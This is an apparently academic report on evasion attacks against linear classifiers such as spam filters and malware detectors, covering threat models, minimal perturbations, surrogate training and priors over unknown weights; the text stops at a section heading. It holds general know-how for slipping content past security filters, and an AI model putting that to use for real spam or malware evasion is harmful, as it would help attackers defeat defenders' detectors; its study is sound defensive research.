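# Evasion attacks on linear classifiers when the attacker knows the model's specification but not its training data

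## What is an evasion attack on a linear classifier, and what might the attacker know?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, and a linear classifier does so by adding up weighted evidence. In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that a trained classifier puts it in the wrong category. The first well-studied cases involved spam filters. Dalvi and co-workers in 2004, and Lowd and Meek soon afterwards, showed that a few careful changes could get a spam email past a linear filter while keeping it readable (Biggio and Roli, 2017, *Wild Patterns*). Researchers now call such altered inputs adversarial examples. Much of the later work concerns neural networks, but for a linear classifier, anyone who knows the weights can calculate the exact effect of any alteration with a one-line formula.

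The defender trains and runs the classifier, which is the target of the attack. The attacker alters inputs to try to make the target mislabel them.

### A small spam filter

Suppose a filter describes each email by three numbers, its features: how often the words "prize", "free" and "meeting" occur. Together they form the input x. The filter has one weight for each feature, collected in a vector w, and a constant b called the intercept. It computes a score,

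w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b,

and labels the email spam (+1) if the score is positive and legitimate (−1) otherwise. Take the invented values w = (2, 1, −1.5) and b = −2. An email with two mentions of "prize", one of "free" and none of "meeting" scores 4 + 1 − 2 = 3, so the filter blocks it. The inputs that score exactly zero make up the decision boundary, which is a flat plane when there are three features and a hyperplane when there are more. The weights fix its tilt and the intercept shifts it.

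Now the spammer writes "pr1ze" for one of the two prizes and adds a line about a meeting. The change to the input, or perturbation, is δ = (−1, 0, 1), and the new score is

w·(x + δ) + b = 3 + w·δ = 3 − 2 − 1.5 = −0.5.

The email gets through. The change in the score, w·δ, depends only on the weights and the edit, so the same edit would also lower any other email's score by 3.5.

A norm measures the size of a vector such as δ. The ℓ₁ norm adds up the absolute changes (here 2), the ℓ₂ norm is the ordinary length (√2, about 1.41), and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change (1). The attacker's budget ε is the largest size allowed for δ under the chosen norm. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) gives the example of a spammer, whose message stops serving its purpose once too many words are altered. The paper fixes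 the budget and lets the attacker push the score as far as possible within it, because a defender can stop an input that only just crosses the boundary by moving the threshold a little. *Adversarial Perturbation Intensity Achieving Chosen Intra-Technique Transferability Level for Logistic Regression* (Gubri, 2018) starts from the other common formulation, the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier's label differ from the true label y, so an email that the filter already mislabels needs no perturbation.

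### Where the weights come from

The defender obtains w and b by training on examples xᵢ with known labels yᵢ. Two standard methods are logistic regression and the linear support vector machine, and in their usual regularised forms both choose the w and b that minimise

½‖w‖² + C · Σᵢ loss(yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)).

The quantity m = yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) is positive when the classifier labels example i correctly. Logistic regression uses the loss log(1 + e^(−m)). It also converts a score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so the email with score 3 has an estimated 95% chance of being spam. The support vector machine uses the loss max(0, 1 − m), which is zero once an example lies far enough on the correct side of the boundary. The result is a boundary with a wide margin, which some examples may violate, adding to the loss. The regularisation term, ½‖w‖², penalises large weights to keep the classifier from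 fitting chance patterns in the training sample. The constant C sets how much the errors count relative to this penalty.

The specification is everything except the data that determines the outcome of training: the features, the type of model, the regularisation and the method of fitting. The documentation for *LogisticRegression* in scikit-learn, a widely used software library, lists settings for the solver, the stopping tolerance, the maximum number of iterations and the random seed. The library also applies regularisation with C = 1.0 by default. If a defender keeps the defaults, that part of the specification is effectively public.

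The training settings can considerably change a model's weights. Gubri fitted an unregularised logistic regression to a public collection of labelled emails with two different algorithms, iteratively reweighted least squares and a solver called liblinear. Accuracy on unseen emails was nearly the same, at 92.61% and 92.75%, but the weight on one feature was −48.08 with the first algorithm and −3.07 with the second. An attacker who guessed the wrong algorithm would have been wrong about that weight by a factor of more than fifteen and could not have detected the error from the accuracy.

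### Evasion and poisoning

Attackers can also interfere with training. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), separates poisoning from evasion by the stage at which the attack occurs. In a poisoning attack, the adversary inserts or changes training examples, or tampers with the model directly, so that the defender ends up with different weights. An evasion attack takes place after deployment and leaves w and b unchanged. Earlier authors called poisoning attacks "causative" and evasion attacks "exploratory".

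Evasion requires control over the input. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, mention a developer who wants a malware detector to block a competitor's harmless app. The developer cannot edit that app, so they would have to poison the detector's training data instead. A spammer can use evasion because the spammer writes the email. In an evasion attack, the spammer cannot change the filter's weights, and the remaining question is how much the spammer knows about them.

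### The parts of the attacker's knowledge

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, divide what an attacker may know into five components. For the spam filter they are:

- the training set or some of it, meaning the emails and labels that the defender used;
- the feature representation, here the fact that the filter counts those three words;
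- the learning algorithm and the form of its decision function, for instance that logistic regression produced a linear classifier;
- the trained parameters, that is, the numbers 2, 1, −1.5 and −2;
- feedback from the deployed classifier, such as the labels it gives to emails that the attacker submits.

The specification includes the features and the algorithm, and Gubri explicitly adds the regularisation and fitting settings. The components overlap in what they reveal. For example, an attacker who has the weights and the feature representation can compute the classifier's label for any email, so they don't need feedback.

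Suciu and colleagues use a slightly different scheme, whose four parts are features, algorithm, instances (the training examples) and leverage. Leverage is the set of features that the attacker can modify, so it describes what the attacker can do more than what the attacker knows. They proposed the scheme partly because researchers had used "black-box" inconsistently. In one study the black-box attacker knew the full feature representation, and in another the attacker had access only to the raw data.

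### White-box, grey-box and black-box

In NIST's taxonomy, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the model architecture and the hyperparameters (settings such as C). A black-box attacker has minimal or no knowledge, but may be able to submit queries and see the predictions. Grey-box attacks cover everything in between, and the taxonomy gives two examples: an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters, and one who knows "the model and its parameters but not the training data". The difference is large for a linear classifier, because only the second attacker knows the weight vector w.

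The meaning of "white-box" also varies somewhat. The same taxonomy's description of white-box evasion requires full knowledge of the architecture and parameters but leaves out the training data. An attacker who has the weights but has never seen the data is therefore grey-box by the general definition and, on a natural reading, white-box by the description of evasion. Biggio and Roli include the training data in perfect knowledge, which they equate with white-box. In the 2014 chapter on support vector machines, Biggio and colleagues had instead assumed that even an evasion attacker with perfect knowledge lacks the training set.

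The word "architecture" is also ambiguous. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, an early study of attacks on neural networks, define a network's architecture to include the values of its weights. So when they claim to craft adversarial examples from knowledge of the architecture alone, they assume the attacker knows the weights. In NIST's usage, an attacker can know the architecture without knowing the weights.

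It is safer to define the attacker's knowledge by the target's weights. In this report, an attacker has perfect knowledge if it knows the weights exactly, with or without the training data, and limited knowledge otherwise.

### Two readings of "knows the model but not the data"

On one reading of this phrase, the attacker has the weights, and the training data then no longer matter for evasion. The target labels an altered input by the sign of w·(x + δ) + b, which depends on the training data only through w and b. Two training sets that lead to the same w and b therefore lead to the same label for every input, so the attacker would learn nothing more from the data about whether δ works. Papernot and colleagues note that their algorithm needs the trained parameters but not the data set. Suciu and colleagues mark knowledge of the training instances as irrelevant when they classify an evasion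 attack by Carlini and Wagner that assumes complete knowledge of the model and its parameters.

Gubri uses the other reading, in which the attacker knows the specification but has not seen the training data, so the weights are what he calls "fixed but unknown". Suppose the defender had trained the spam filter on a different batch of emails from the same source and obtained w = (1.5, 1.3, −0.8) and b = −1.9. The original email now scores 3 + 1.3 − 1.9 = 2.4. The spammer's edit lowers the score by 1.5 + 0.8 = 2.3, which leaves 0.1, so the filter still blocks the message. The same edit evades the original filter but not this one, even though the two share a specification and have broadly similar weights.

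On this second reading the data matter a great deal, because together with the specification they would determine the weights. Suppose that training is deterministic. Then the specification S defines a function T_S that maps a data set D to a single result, (w, b) = T_S(D). An attacker who holds both S and D can compute T_S(D) and get an exact copy of the target classifier, as Gubri also observes, so the attacker again has perfect knowledge.

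How exact the copy can be depends on the fitting method. For logistic regression with the penalty ½‖w‖², the objective above is strictly convex and has exactly one minimum as long as both classes occur in the training data. Any solver run to convergence will reach that minimum, up to its tolerance and rounding error. Without the penalty, there is no finite minimum if some boundary separates the two classes of training examples perfectly, because larger weights then always fit better. In that case, the defender's final weights depend on when the solver stops. If the solver visits the examples in random order, an exact copy may also require the random seed. The specification should therefore include the solver, the tolerance and the seed.

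The table sets out the three situations.

| | Has the weights, not the data | Has the specification and the data | Has the specification, not the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | unseen, and of no further use | known | unseen |
| Features | known | known | known |
| Algorithm and settings | no longer needed | known | known |
| Weights | known | computable by retraining | unknown |
| Kind of knowledge | perfect | perfect, if training is deterministic | limited |

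In the reverse case, the attacker has the data but not the learning algorithm, for example because the defender trained on a public data set. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) counts this as limited knowledge too, and its attacker trains a different type of model on the true data as a substitute. This case raises separate problems because the error comes from the choice of model, not from the sample.

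### The threat model

From here on, the attacker knows the classifier's specification but not its training data. The defender has trained a linear classifier on a private sample. The attacker knows the features, the type of model, the regularisation and the fitting method, and can collect fresh labelled examples from the same source as the defender's sample. With these the attacker trains a surrogate classifier, whose weights w_A estimate the defender's weights w_D. As in Gubri's setting, the attacker sends no queries to the defender's classifier and so gets no feedback before the attack. Biggio and colleagues allow queries in their 2013 version of limited knowledge, where the attacker may have the defender's classifier label the surrogate data.

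In their 2014 chapter, Biggio and colleagues defend assumptions like the one here, that the attacker knows the model's whole specification. They cite a familiar principle of computer security: a system that is safe only while its design stays secret may fail badly once the secret gets out. They conclude that an evaluation should normally assume the attacker knows at least the features and the learning algorithm. Some real systems do keep part of their design secret. Suciu and colleagues describe a commercial malware detector that may combine a publicly known architecture with proprietary data, which fits the threat model well. But the detector may also use undisclosed features, such as reputation scores, which the threat model assumes the attacker knows.

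The assumption about fresh data is the more demanding one. An attacker can gather spam and legitimate mail from other accounts, or record network traffic while an intrusion detector is running, to use two examples from Biggio and colleagues. But the attacker's examples must follow the same probability distribution as the defender's. If the defender's users write about different things from the people whose mail the attacker collected, the surrogate will learn the wrong weights however many emails it is trained on.

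Gubri also simplifies the problem by assuming that both parties have large samples, which his approximations need, and that the attacker can change every feature by any real amount. Real attackers can be more constrained, since word counts are whole numbers and an attacker who edits a malicious PDF file can often add content but not safely remove it. Under these assumptions, the attacker's ignorance comes only from the random draw of the defender's training sample, so a probability distribution can describe the unknown weights.

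## What can an attacker guarantee who knows the weights exactly?

Before sending anything, an attacker who knows the weights exactly can calculate the smallest perturbation that will change the classifier's label. That minimum is the baseline for an attacker who has to estimate the weights, who will generally have to move the input further to allow for error in the estimate.

### The smallest successful perturbation

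Let s = w·x + b be the score of an input, and suppose that s is positive. To change the label, the attacker has to bring the score down to zero or below, so it needs a perturbation with w·δ ≤ −s. How far a perturbation of a given size can shift the score depends on the norm that measures the size. The dual norm of w, written ‖w‖_*, is the largest value that w·v can take when v has size at most 1 (*Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) gives the standard definition). Scaling v up or down shows that every perturbation satisfies

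|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_* · ‖δ‖.

A perturbation smaller than s/‖w‖_* therefore cannot bring the score to zero, whatever its direction. One of exactly that size can, if it points the right way. The minimum is

ε_min = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_*.

The absolute value covers inputs with a negative score, which the attacker raises instead of lowering. ε_min is the distance from x to the decision boundary in the attacker's norm. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) gives the same expression for all ℓp norms. The dual of the ℓp norm is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so ℓ₂ is its own dual, and ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ are duals of each other.

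The best direction also depends on the norm. Under ℓ₂ the attacker moves straight towards the boundary, along w itself: δ = −s·w/‖w‖₂². Under ℓ∞ every feature may move by the same amount at no extra cost, so the attacker moves all of them, each against the sign of its weight: δᵢ = −(s/‖w‖₁)·sign(wᵢ). Under ℓ₁ the features share one allowance. The attacker does best to spend it all on the feature j with the largest absolute weight, with δⱼ = −s/wⱼ and no other change. For p between 1 and infinity, *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) uses a general formula that it credits to Melachrinoudis (1997), which amounts to

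δᵢ = −(s/‖w‖_q) · sign(wᵢ) · (|wᵢ|/‖w‖_q)^(q−1).

Setting q = 2 gives back the ℓ₂ solution.

Take w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 1). The score is 9 + 4 − 5 = 8, and the three norms give these attacks:

| Attacker's norm | Dual norm of w | Smallest size | Perturbation | Altered input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₂ | ‖w‖₂ = 5 | 8/5 = 1.6 | (−0.96, −1.28) | (2.04, −0.28) |
| ℓ∞ | ‖w‖₁ = 7 | 8/7 ≈ 1.14 | (−1.14, −1.14) | (1.86, −0.14) |
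| ℓ₁ | ‖w‖∞ = 4 | 8/4 = 2 | (0, −2) | (3, −1) |

All three altered inputs score exactly zero, and classifiers differ in how they label a zero. The spam filter above passes such an email as legitimate, but another detector might block it. The attacker can make this difference irrelevant with a slightly larger change. An ℓ₂ step of 1.7 in the same direction gives a score of 8 − 5 × 1.7 = −0.5, which is certain to change the label because the calculation involves no randomness.

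The defender can also use ε_min as a guarantee that no smaller perturbation will work. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, showed that this guarantee is exact in real arithmetic but can fail on a computer, because rounding may make the computed distance slightly too large. They searched for label-changing inputs between the true and computed distances. When they also computed the size of the perturbation with ordinary rounding, the search succeeded in over 50% of cases on random linear classifiers and in up to 23% on a support vector machine for handwritten digits. An attacker who doesn't need to stay inside a certified distance can avoid these rounding problems by taking a step that exceeds the minimum by more than the rounding error.

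The appropriate norm depends on what the alteration costs. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, associate ℓ₁ with text, where a spammer wants to change as few words as possible, and ℓ₂ with images, where many faint changes may be preferable to a few obvious ones. Xiao, Stibor and Eckert, in *Evasion Attack of Multi-Class Linear Classifiers*, use a weighted ℓ₁ cost, which can differ between features. They prove that when all features cost the same to change, at least one minimum-cost attack changes a single feature, if the limits on feature values allow it. When costs differ, an attacker on a two-class linear classifier minimizes the cost by changing the feature that moves the score most per unit of cost. If the second feature in the example cost twice as much to change as the first, the attacker would lower the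 first by 8/3, at a cost of 2.67, because lowering the second by 2 would cost 4.

### When the weights are not enough

An attacker with a budget below ε_min cannot succeed. With a budget of ε, the lowest score the attacker can reach is s − ε‖w‖_*. In the example, an ℓ₂ budget of 1.5 leaves a score of at least 0.5. An attacker with perfect knowledge can calculate this in advance, so the success probability of any perturbation is either 0 or 1.

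The formula also assumes that every feature can take any real value, which is false in the example if the features are word counts. All three altered inputs have a negative second feature, but a count cannot fall below zero. The attacker can therefore reduce the second feature by at most 1, which lowers the score by 4, and must lower it by another 4 through the first feature. The smallest perturbation is then (−4/3, −1) under all three norms, with an ℓ₁ size of 2.33 instead of 2. Counts must also be whole numbers, which raises the ℓ₁ minimum to 3. The attacker can reach this minimum by removing two occurrences of the first word and one of the second, which lowers the score to −2.

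Images have a similar limit because pixel values must lie in a fixed range, and *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) includes such limits in its definition of the minimal perturbation. Finding this perturbation remains easy for a linear classifier as long as the features can vary continuously within their ranges. Xiao and colleagues study an attacker who does not know the weights, but they solved the problem directly from the weights to obtain the true minimum costs as a benchmark.

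Other features can go up but not down. Demontis and colleagues describe a detector that counts 114 keywords in PDF files, each standing for an action the file performs. They allowed their simulated attacker only to increase the counts, so that the malicious file would keep working. Such an attacker can lower a positive score only through features with negative weights. In the formula for ε_min, this means replacing each negative weight in w with its absolute value and every other weight with zero. The earlier spam filter, with weights (2, 1, −1.5), has one such feature, so a spammer whose email scores 3 could get it through by adding two mentions of "meeting". With w = (3, 4), every addition raises the score, so no budget is large enough for evasion.

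Yes-or-no features set a different limit, because each can change only once. Demontis and colleagues used such features in their spam filter, which recorded whether each of 200 terms occurred in an email. The attacker can switch features in order of how much each switch lowers the score, stopping when the score crosses zero, but may run out of features first. With w = (3, 4) again but b = 1 and x = (1, 1), the score is still 8 and the formula still gives an ℓ₁ minimum of 2, yet switching both features off leaves a score of 1.

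Finally, even if every feature has a permitted value, there may be no real object with that combination of values. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) studies Drebin, a linear detector of Android malware that records which permissions, system calls and other strings an app contains. The paper defines the attack as a search over modified apps, rather than feature vectors, for the lowest-scoring app whose malicious code still works. For example, an app that secretly sends text messages needs permission to send them, so the attacker cannot remove that feature, however large its weight.

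In all these cases the attacker still knows the score of every input exactly, but because of the constraints there may be no successful perturbation within the attacker's limits.

### Is crossing the boundary a real error?

A changed label is a mistake only if the altered input still belongs to its original class. A spammer who deletes the whole advertisement will get the email delivered, but the filter has made no error, because the email is no longer spam.

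The worked example shows how this can happen with a minimal attack. Suppose an input is truly positive when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.9. The original input (3, 1) has a sum of 4, so the classifier labeled it correctly. The ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ attacks reduce the sum to about 1.76 and 1.71, so those altered inputs are truly negative. The ℓ₁ attack, enlarged slightly to (0, −2.05), gives a score of −0.2 and a sum of 1.95, so the classifier mislabels a positive input.

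Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026) formally separate the two kinds of attack in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, first circulated in 2025. They assume that a true linear score w₀·x determines the label, or the probability of each label. A perturbation δ within the budget is a consistent attack if it changes the classifier's label and leaves the true score unchanged, which means w₀·δ = 0.

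This requirement is stricter than keeping the true label the same. The ℓ₁ attack above preserves the label but is not consistent, because it lowers the true score (the sum minus 1.9) from 2.1 to 0.05. The paper acknowledges the difference and treats its results as lower bounds on the damage that label-preserving attacks can do.

The condition w₀·δ = 0 changes which weights matter. Split the classifier's weights into a multiple of the true weights and a remainder at right angles to them:

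w = c·w₀ + w_⊥, with c = (w·w₀)/‖w₀‖₂².

For a consistent attack, w·δ = w_⊥·δ, because the component of w along w₀ contributes nothing. The smallest consistent attack under ℓ₂ therefore has size |s|/‖w_⊥‖₂. (The paper omits the intercept, but including it in s does not affect the argument.) In the example, w₀ = (1, 1), so c = 3.5 and w_⊥ = (−0.5, 0.5). The minimum size rises from 1.6 to 11.3, achieved by the perturbation (8, −8). For other norms, the denominator is d_*(w), the smallest value of ‖w − νw₀‖_* over all numbers ν, which is the dual-norm distance from w to the line through the origin and w₀. This distance is never larger than ‖w‖_*, so a consistent attack never needs a smaller perturbation than an unrestricted one. If the classifier has learned the true direction exactly, d_*(w) is zero and no consistent attack exists at any budget.

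In two dimensions, then, a fairly accurate classifier looks safe from consistent attacks. The picture changes with many features. If the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, the score is Gaussian too, with variance wᵀΣw. A consistent attack exists when the score is closer to zero than ε·d_*(w), which has probability

2Φ(ε·d_*(w)/√(wᵀΣw)) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose there are D uncorrelated features, each with variance 1/D, so that a typical input has a length of about 1. Under ℓ₂ the probability then becomes 2Φ(ε·√D·sin θ) − 1, where θ is the angle between the learned and the true weights. That angle is 8.1° in the example. Keeping it fixed and setting ε = 0.1, a tenth of the typical input's length, gives a probability of 3.6% with 10 features, 35% with 1,000 and over 99.99% with 100,000.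 For comparison, an unrestricted attack with 1,000 features and the same budget exists for 99.8% of inputs.

These percentages overstate the number of new errors because the formula also counts label changes that correct an existing mistake. If the true score determines the label without noise, a classifier that is 8.1° off mislabels 8.1/180 = 4.5% of such inputs before any attack, so the overstatement is small here. Vilucchio and colleagues define a separate error measure that counts only inputs the classifier had labelled correctly.

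More training data reduces the angle between the estimated and true weights. In calculations for large samples and many features, the error from consistent attacks fell faster than the error from unrestricted ones as the number of examples per feature grew. But when the true weights can take any value in a continuous range, even the best possible estimator leaves some misalignment at a finite number of examples per feature, so some consistent attacks remain possible.

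An attacker who knows the classifier exactly cannot compute a consistent attack from that alone, because the calculation also requires w₀, which the defender does not have either. A real attacker has to judge in some other way whether the altered input still serves its purpose. A spammer, for example, may only need to reread the email.

### Regularising with the dual norm

The defender might try to increase ε_min by penalising its denominator, ‖w‖_*, in training. Halving both w and b would only halve the score and leave the boundary where it was, but the penalty has an effect because the training loss is still lower when scores on the correct side are large. When some boundary separates the training classes, there are classifiers that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, drawing on earlier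 work by Ben-Tal and others, shows that the one with the smallest dual norm also has the largest distance between its boundary and the nearest training example. For ℓ₂ attacks, the matching penalty is the usual ½‖w‖², which standard settings already include.

Vilucchio and colleagues recommend the same penalty against consistent attacks because d_*(w) cannot exceed ‖w‖_*. This puts an upper bound on the vulnerability, but a smaller ‖w‖_* does not guarantee a smaller d_*(w). Their own analysis of training uses only the ordinary ℓ₂ penalty.

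The evidence for unrestricted attacks is more direct. On spam and PDF malware, Demontis and colleagues found that a support vector machine with an ℓ∞ penalty held up best when the attacker wanted to change few features. That penalty restrains the largest weight, which is the one an ℓ₁ attacker exploits. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) compares penalties for classifiers trained on worst-case perturbed examples. Against ℓ∞ attacks, the dual ℓ₁ penalty beat the ℓ₂ penalty when training data were scarce and the attacker's budget was large. As the budget increased, the best penalty moved smoothly from ℓ₂ to ℓ₁, and at intermediate budgets a norm between the two beat both. A defender who expects only small perturbations may therefore lose accuracy by switching fully to the dual norm.

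## How does not knowing the training data become a prior over the weights?

The defender's training set D is a random draw from its source, so the weights that the specification S produces from it, w_D = T_S(D), are random too. *Uncertainty and Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* (2021) describes the same mechanism in medicine, where a different sample of patients could have led developers to a different risk model and a different treatment decision. An attacker who knows S and the source of the data can't know w_D, but can work out how often each possible value would come up. That distribution is the attacker's prior over the weights. It is called a prior because it describes what the attacker knows before querying the target, though the attacker may have used a lot of its own data to construct it.

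### The α-adversarial example

Gubri builds this uncertainty into the definition of an adversarial example. The attacker chooses a success probability α and looks for the δ that

minimises ‖δ‖ subject to P[F(x + δ; w_D) ≠ y] ≥ α.

Here F is the defender's type of classifier and y is the true label. The solution, an α-adversarial example, is the smallest alteration that the target mislabels with probability at least α under the attacker's prior.

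The prior has two layers. The first is a distribution over F, which covers the features, the preprocessing, the type of model and its structure. The second is a distribution over the fitted parameters given F, which includes any uncertainty about the regularisation and the fitting method. Suppose a spammer thinks that a filter is a logistic regression with probability 0.8 and a support vector machine with probability 0.2. If an edit would succeed against 95% of the logistic regression's possible weights and 60% of the support vector machine's, its success probability is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.88, which is slightly too low for α = 0.9.

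If the attacker has perfect knowledge, neither layer contains any uncertainty, so every success probability is 0 or 1. For any α above zero, the definition then reduces to the smallest perturbation that makes the label wrong. In this threat model, the attacker knows the whole specification but not the training data, so only the weights remain random.

α is the chance that the target classifier misclassifies the altered example, which is different from the probability that a classifier assigns to a label. For one spam email, Gubri set α = 0.95, meaning a 95% chance that the target would let the altered email through. The surrogate assigned the altered versions a 1.0% or 2.0% probability of being spam, depending on whether its training included a ridge penalty. One of his cat photographs already had an 88% chance of being misclassified by the target, so α = 0.75 required no perturbation.

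### The normal prior for logistic regression

For logistic regression with a large training sample, statistical theory gives the second layer almost directly. To keep the formulas short, let w include the intercept as an extra entry, and give every input an extra feature that always equals 1. Assume the logistic model is correct, with true weights w₀. Let πᵢ be the model's probability that training email i is spam, and let tᵢ be 1 if it is spam and 0 otherwise.

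Training without regularisation finds the weights at which the gradient of the total loss is zero. The gradient is

g(w) = Σᵢ (πᵢ − tᵢ) xᵢ,

and its rate of change, the curvature of the loss, is

H = Σᵢ πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ = XᵀWX.

X is the matrix with one training email per row, and W is a diagonal matrix with the values πᵢ(1 − πᵢ). H is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data determine the weights. An email with πᵢ = 0.5 has an entry of 0.25 in W, and one with πᵢ = 0.99 has an entry of about 0.01, because a label that was nearly certain in advance gives little information about the weights.

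The distribution of w_D follows in three steps. Near w₀ the gradient is roughly linear, so setting it to zero at w_D gives w_D − w₀ ≈ −H⁻¹g(w₀). Next, each label has mean πᵢ and variance πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) under the true weights, so g(w₀) has mean zero and covariance H, which makes the covariance of w_D equal to H⁻¹HH⁻¹ = H⁻¹. Finally, g(w₀) is a sum of many independent terms and is therefore close to normal. In large samples, then,

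w_D ~ N(w₀, (XᵀWX)⁻¹), approximately.

*A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (Sur and Candès, 2018) describes this classical result, which requires the number of features to stay fixed while the sample grows. Software that reports standard errors for a logistic regression uses the same matrix, with the fitted weights in place of the unknown true ones.

Suppose a spam filter has one feature, whether an email contains "prize", and is trained on 1,000 emails. Half contain the word, and 80% of those are spam, compared with 20% of the rest. The fitted intercept is −1.39 and the weight is 2.77. Each group contributes 500 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 80 to the 2 × 2 information matrix. Its inverse gives a variance of 1/80 = 0.0125 for the intercept, a variance of 0.025 for the weight, and a covariance of −0.0125. The weight therefore has a standard deviation of 0.16 and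 would fall between about 2.46 and 3.08 in 95% of training sets.

The covariance matters because the attack depends on the score, which adds weights together. An email with "prize" scores −1.39 + 2.77 = 1.39, and the variance of that score is 0.0125 + 0.025 − 2 × 0.0125 = 0.0125. An attacker who ignored the covariance would get 0.0375, three times the correct value. In general, the score of an input x has variance xᵀVx, where V is the covariance matrix of the weights, so some inputs have much less certain scores than others. *Effective sample size* (2023) converts this variance into the number of similar cases that effectively support a prediction. For the email with "prize", that number is 500, exactly the number of training emails that contain the word.

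Features that tend to occur together make the individual weights uncertain. van Wieringen (2015), in *Lecture notes on ridge regression*, derives the corresponding covariance for ordinary linear regression, σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, where W drops out because all examples have the same noise variance σ². His example predicts the activity of one gene from four measurements of another. Two of the measurements have a correlation of 0.91, and their coefficients have standard errors of 0.38 and 0.30, compared with 0.06 and 0.08 for the other two. Similarly, if "prize" and "free" nearly always appeared in the same emails, a spam filter's training data would determine the sum of their weights more precisely than either weight alone.

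The feature in Gubri's spam data whose weight depended so heavily on the fitting algorithm is an extreme case. The weight's estimated variance was 1,333 higher under iteratively reweighted least squares than under liblinear, so its standard deviation under the former is at least 36. The two fitted weights differ by 45, which is not much more than one such standard deviation. The data hardly constrain this weight, and an attacker who assumed the wrong algorithm would get both the centre and the spread of the prior wrong.

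### Adding the ridge penalty

The ridge, or L2, penalty adds (k/2)‖w‖² to the total loss for some constant k. Repeating the derivation with the extra term gives

w_D − w₀ ≈ −(H + kI)⁻¹(g(w₀) + kw₀),

where I is the identity matrix, with a zero in the intercept's place if the defender leaves the intercept unpenalised. The random part, g(w₀), still has covariance H, so the covariance of the weights becomes

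(XᵀWX + kI)⁻¹ XᵀWX (XᵀWX + kI)⁻¹.

Gubri takes this formula from *Ridge Estimators in Logistic Regression* (le Cessie and van Houwelingen, 1992). The other term, kw₀, isn't random. It moves the centre of the distribution from w₀ towards zero by (H + kI)⁻¹kw₀.

For each eigenvector of H, the eigenvalue h measures how much information the data carry about the weights in that direction. The penalty multiplies the mean in that direction by h/(h + k) and changes the variance from 1/h to h/(h + k)². With k = 1 and h = 80, the mean shrinks by about 1% and the variance by 2.5%. With h = 1, the mean halves and the variance falls to a quarter. The penalty has the most effect in the directions where the data leave the weights most uncertain, and a strong penalty makes the defender's weights easier to predict.

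Conventions for writing the penalty differ, so an attacker has to convert between them. In the training objective given earlier, where C multiplies the loss, k = 1/C. Gubri's formula has 2λ in place of k. Stanford University's lecture notes *Penalized regression* halve the penalty, so k = λ. scikit-learn's default of C = 1 therefore corresponds to λ = 0.5 in Gubri's formula, and an attacker who entered λ = 1 there would assume twice the real penalty.

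### Why the attacker's own data can stand in

The formulas contain the defender's X and the true weights, and the attacker has neither. But the surrogate shares the target's specification and data source, so if the two samples are equally large, w_A and w_D are independent draws from one distribution. The attacker can then use w_A to estimate that distribution's centre, and V_A, the covariance computed from its own emails, to estimate V_D. This also works for ridge regression, because the penalty biases both classifiers' weights by the same amount. That bias doesn't matter to the attacker, who wants to predict the defender's trained weights rather than the true ones.

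Gubri substitutes w_A and V_A without adjusting for sample size. XᵀWX is a sum over examples, so it grows in proportion to their number. Without a penalty, if the defender has four times as many emails as the attacker, V_D is about V_A/4, and the unadjusted prior's standard deviations are twice as large as they should be. With a penalty, the attacker should rescale XᵀWX before applying the ridge formula. A larger sample also reduces the bias when C is fixed, so the centre of the prior moves as well. These adjustments require at least a guess at the size of the defender's training set.

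### The spread of an estimate and a belief about the truth

The sampling distribution of w_D describes how the fitted weights vary from one training set to the next, while a Bayesian posterior describes what someone who has seen one data set should believe about the true weights w₀. They are easy to confuse because, for a plain logistic regression and a large sample, they have nearly the same covariance, (XᵀWX)⁻¹.

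The attacker's posterior over w₀ and the distribution of the defender's trained weight differ when the two parties have different amounts of data. An attacker with unlimited emails would know w₀ exactly, but the defender in the "prize" example would still have trained on only 1,000 emails, so the target's weight would still vary with a standard deviation of 0.16. If instead the defender had unlimited data, it would learn w₀ every time, and the attacker would be uncertain only about the value of w₀.

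Both kinds of uncertainty are usually present. Because the samples are independent, w_D − w_A has covariance V_D + V_A. In the example, this raises the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.22. Gubri's prior includes only one of the two terms, and a later section examines how that affects the predicted success rate.

With a ridge penalty, the posterior and sampling distributions of the weights differ even when the samples are the same size. According to the Stanford University notes, the ridge estimate is the most probable value of the weights under a normal prior with mean zero and variance 1/k. The posterior covariance is (H + kI)⁻¹. Along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue h, the posterior variance is 1/(h + k), which is always larger than the sampling variance, h/(h + k)². When h = k = 1, the posterior variance is 0.5 and the sampling variance is 0.25. An attacker who used the posterior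 covariance from Bayesian software would therefore overstate how much the defender's ridge weights vary between training sets.

### Other ways to build the prior

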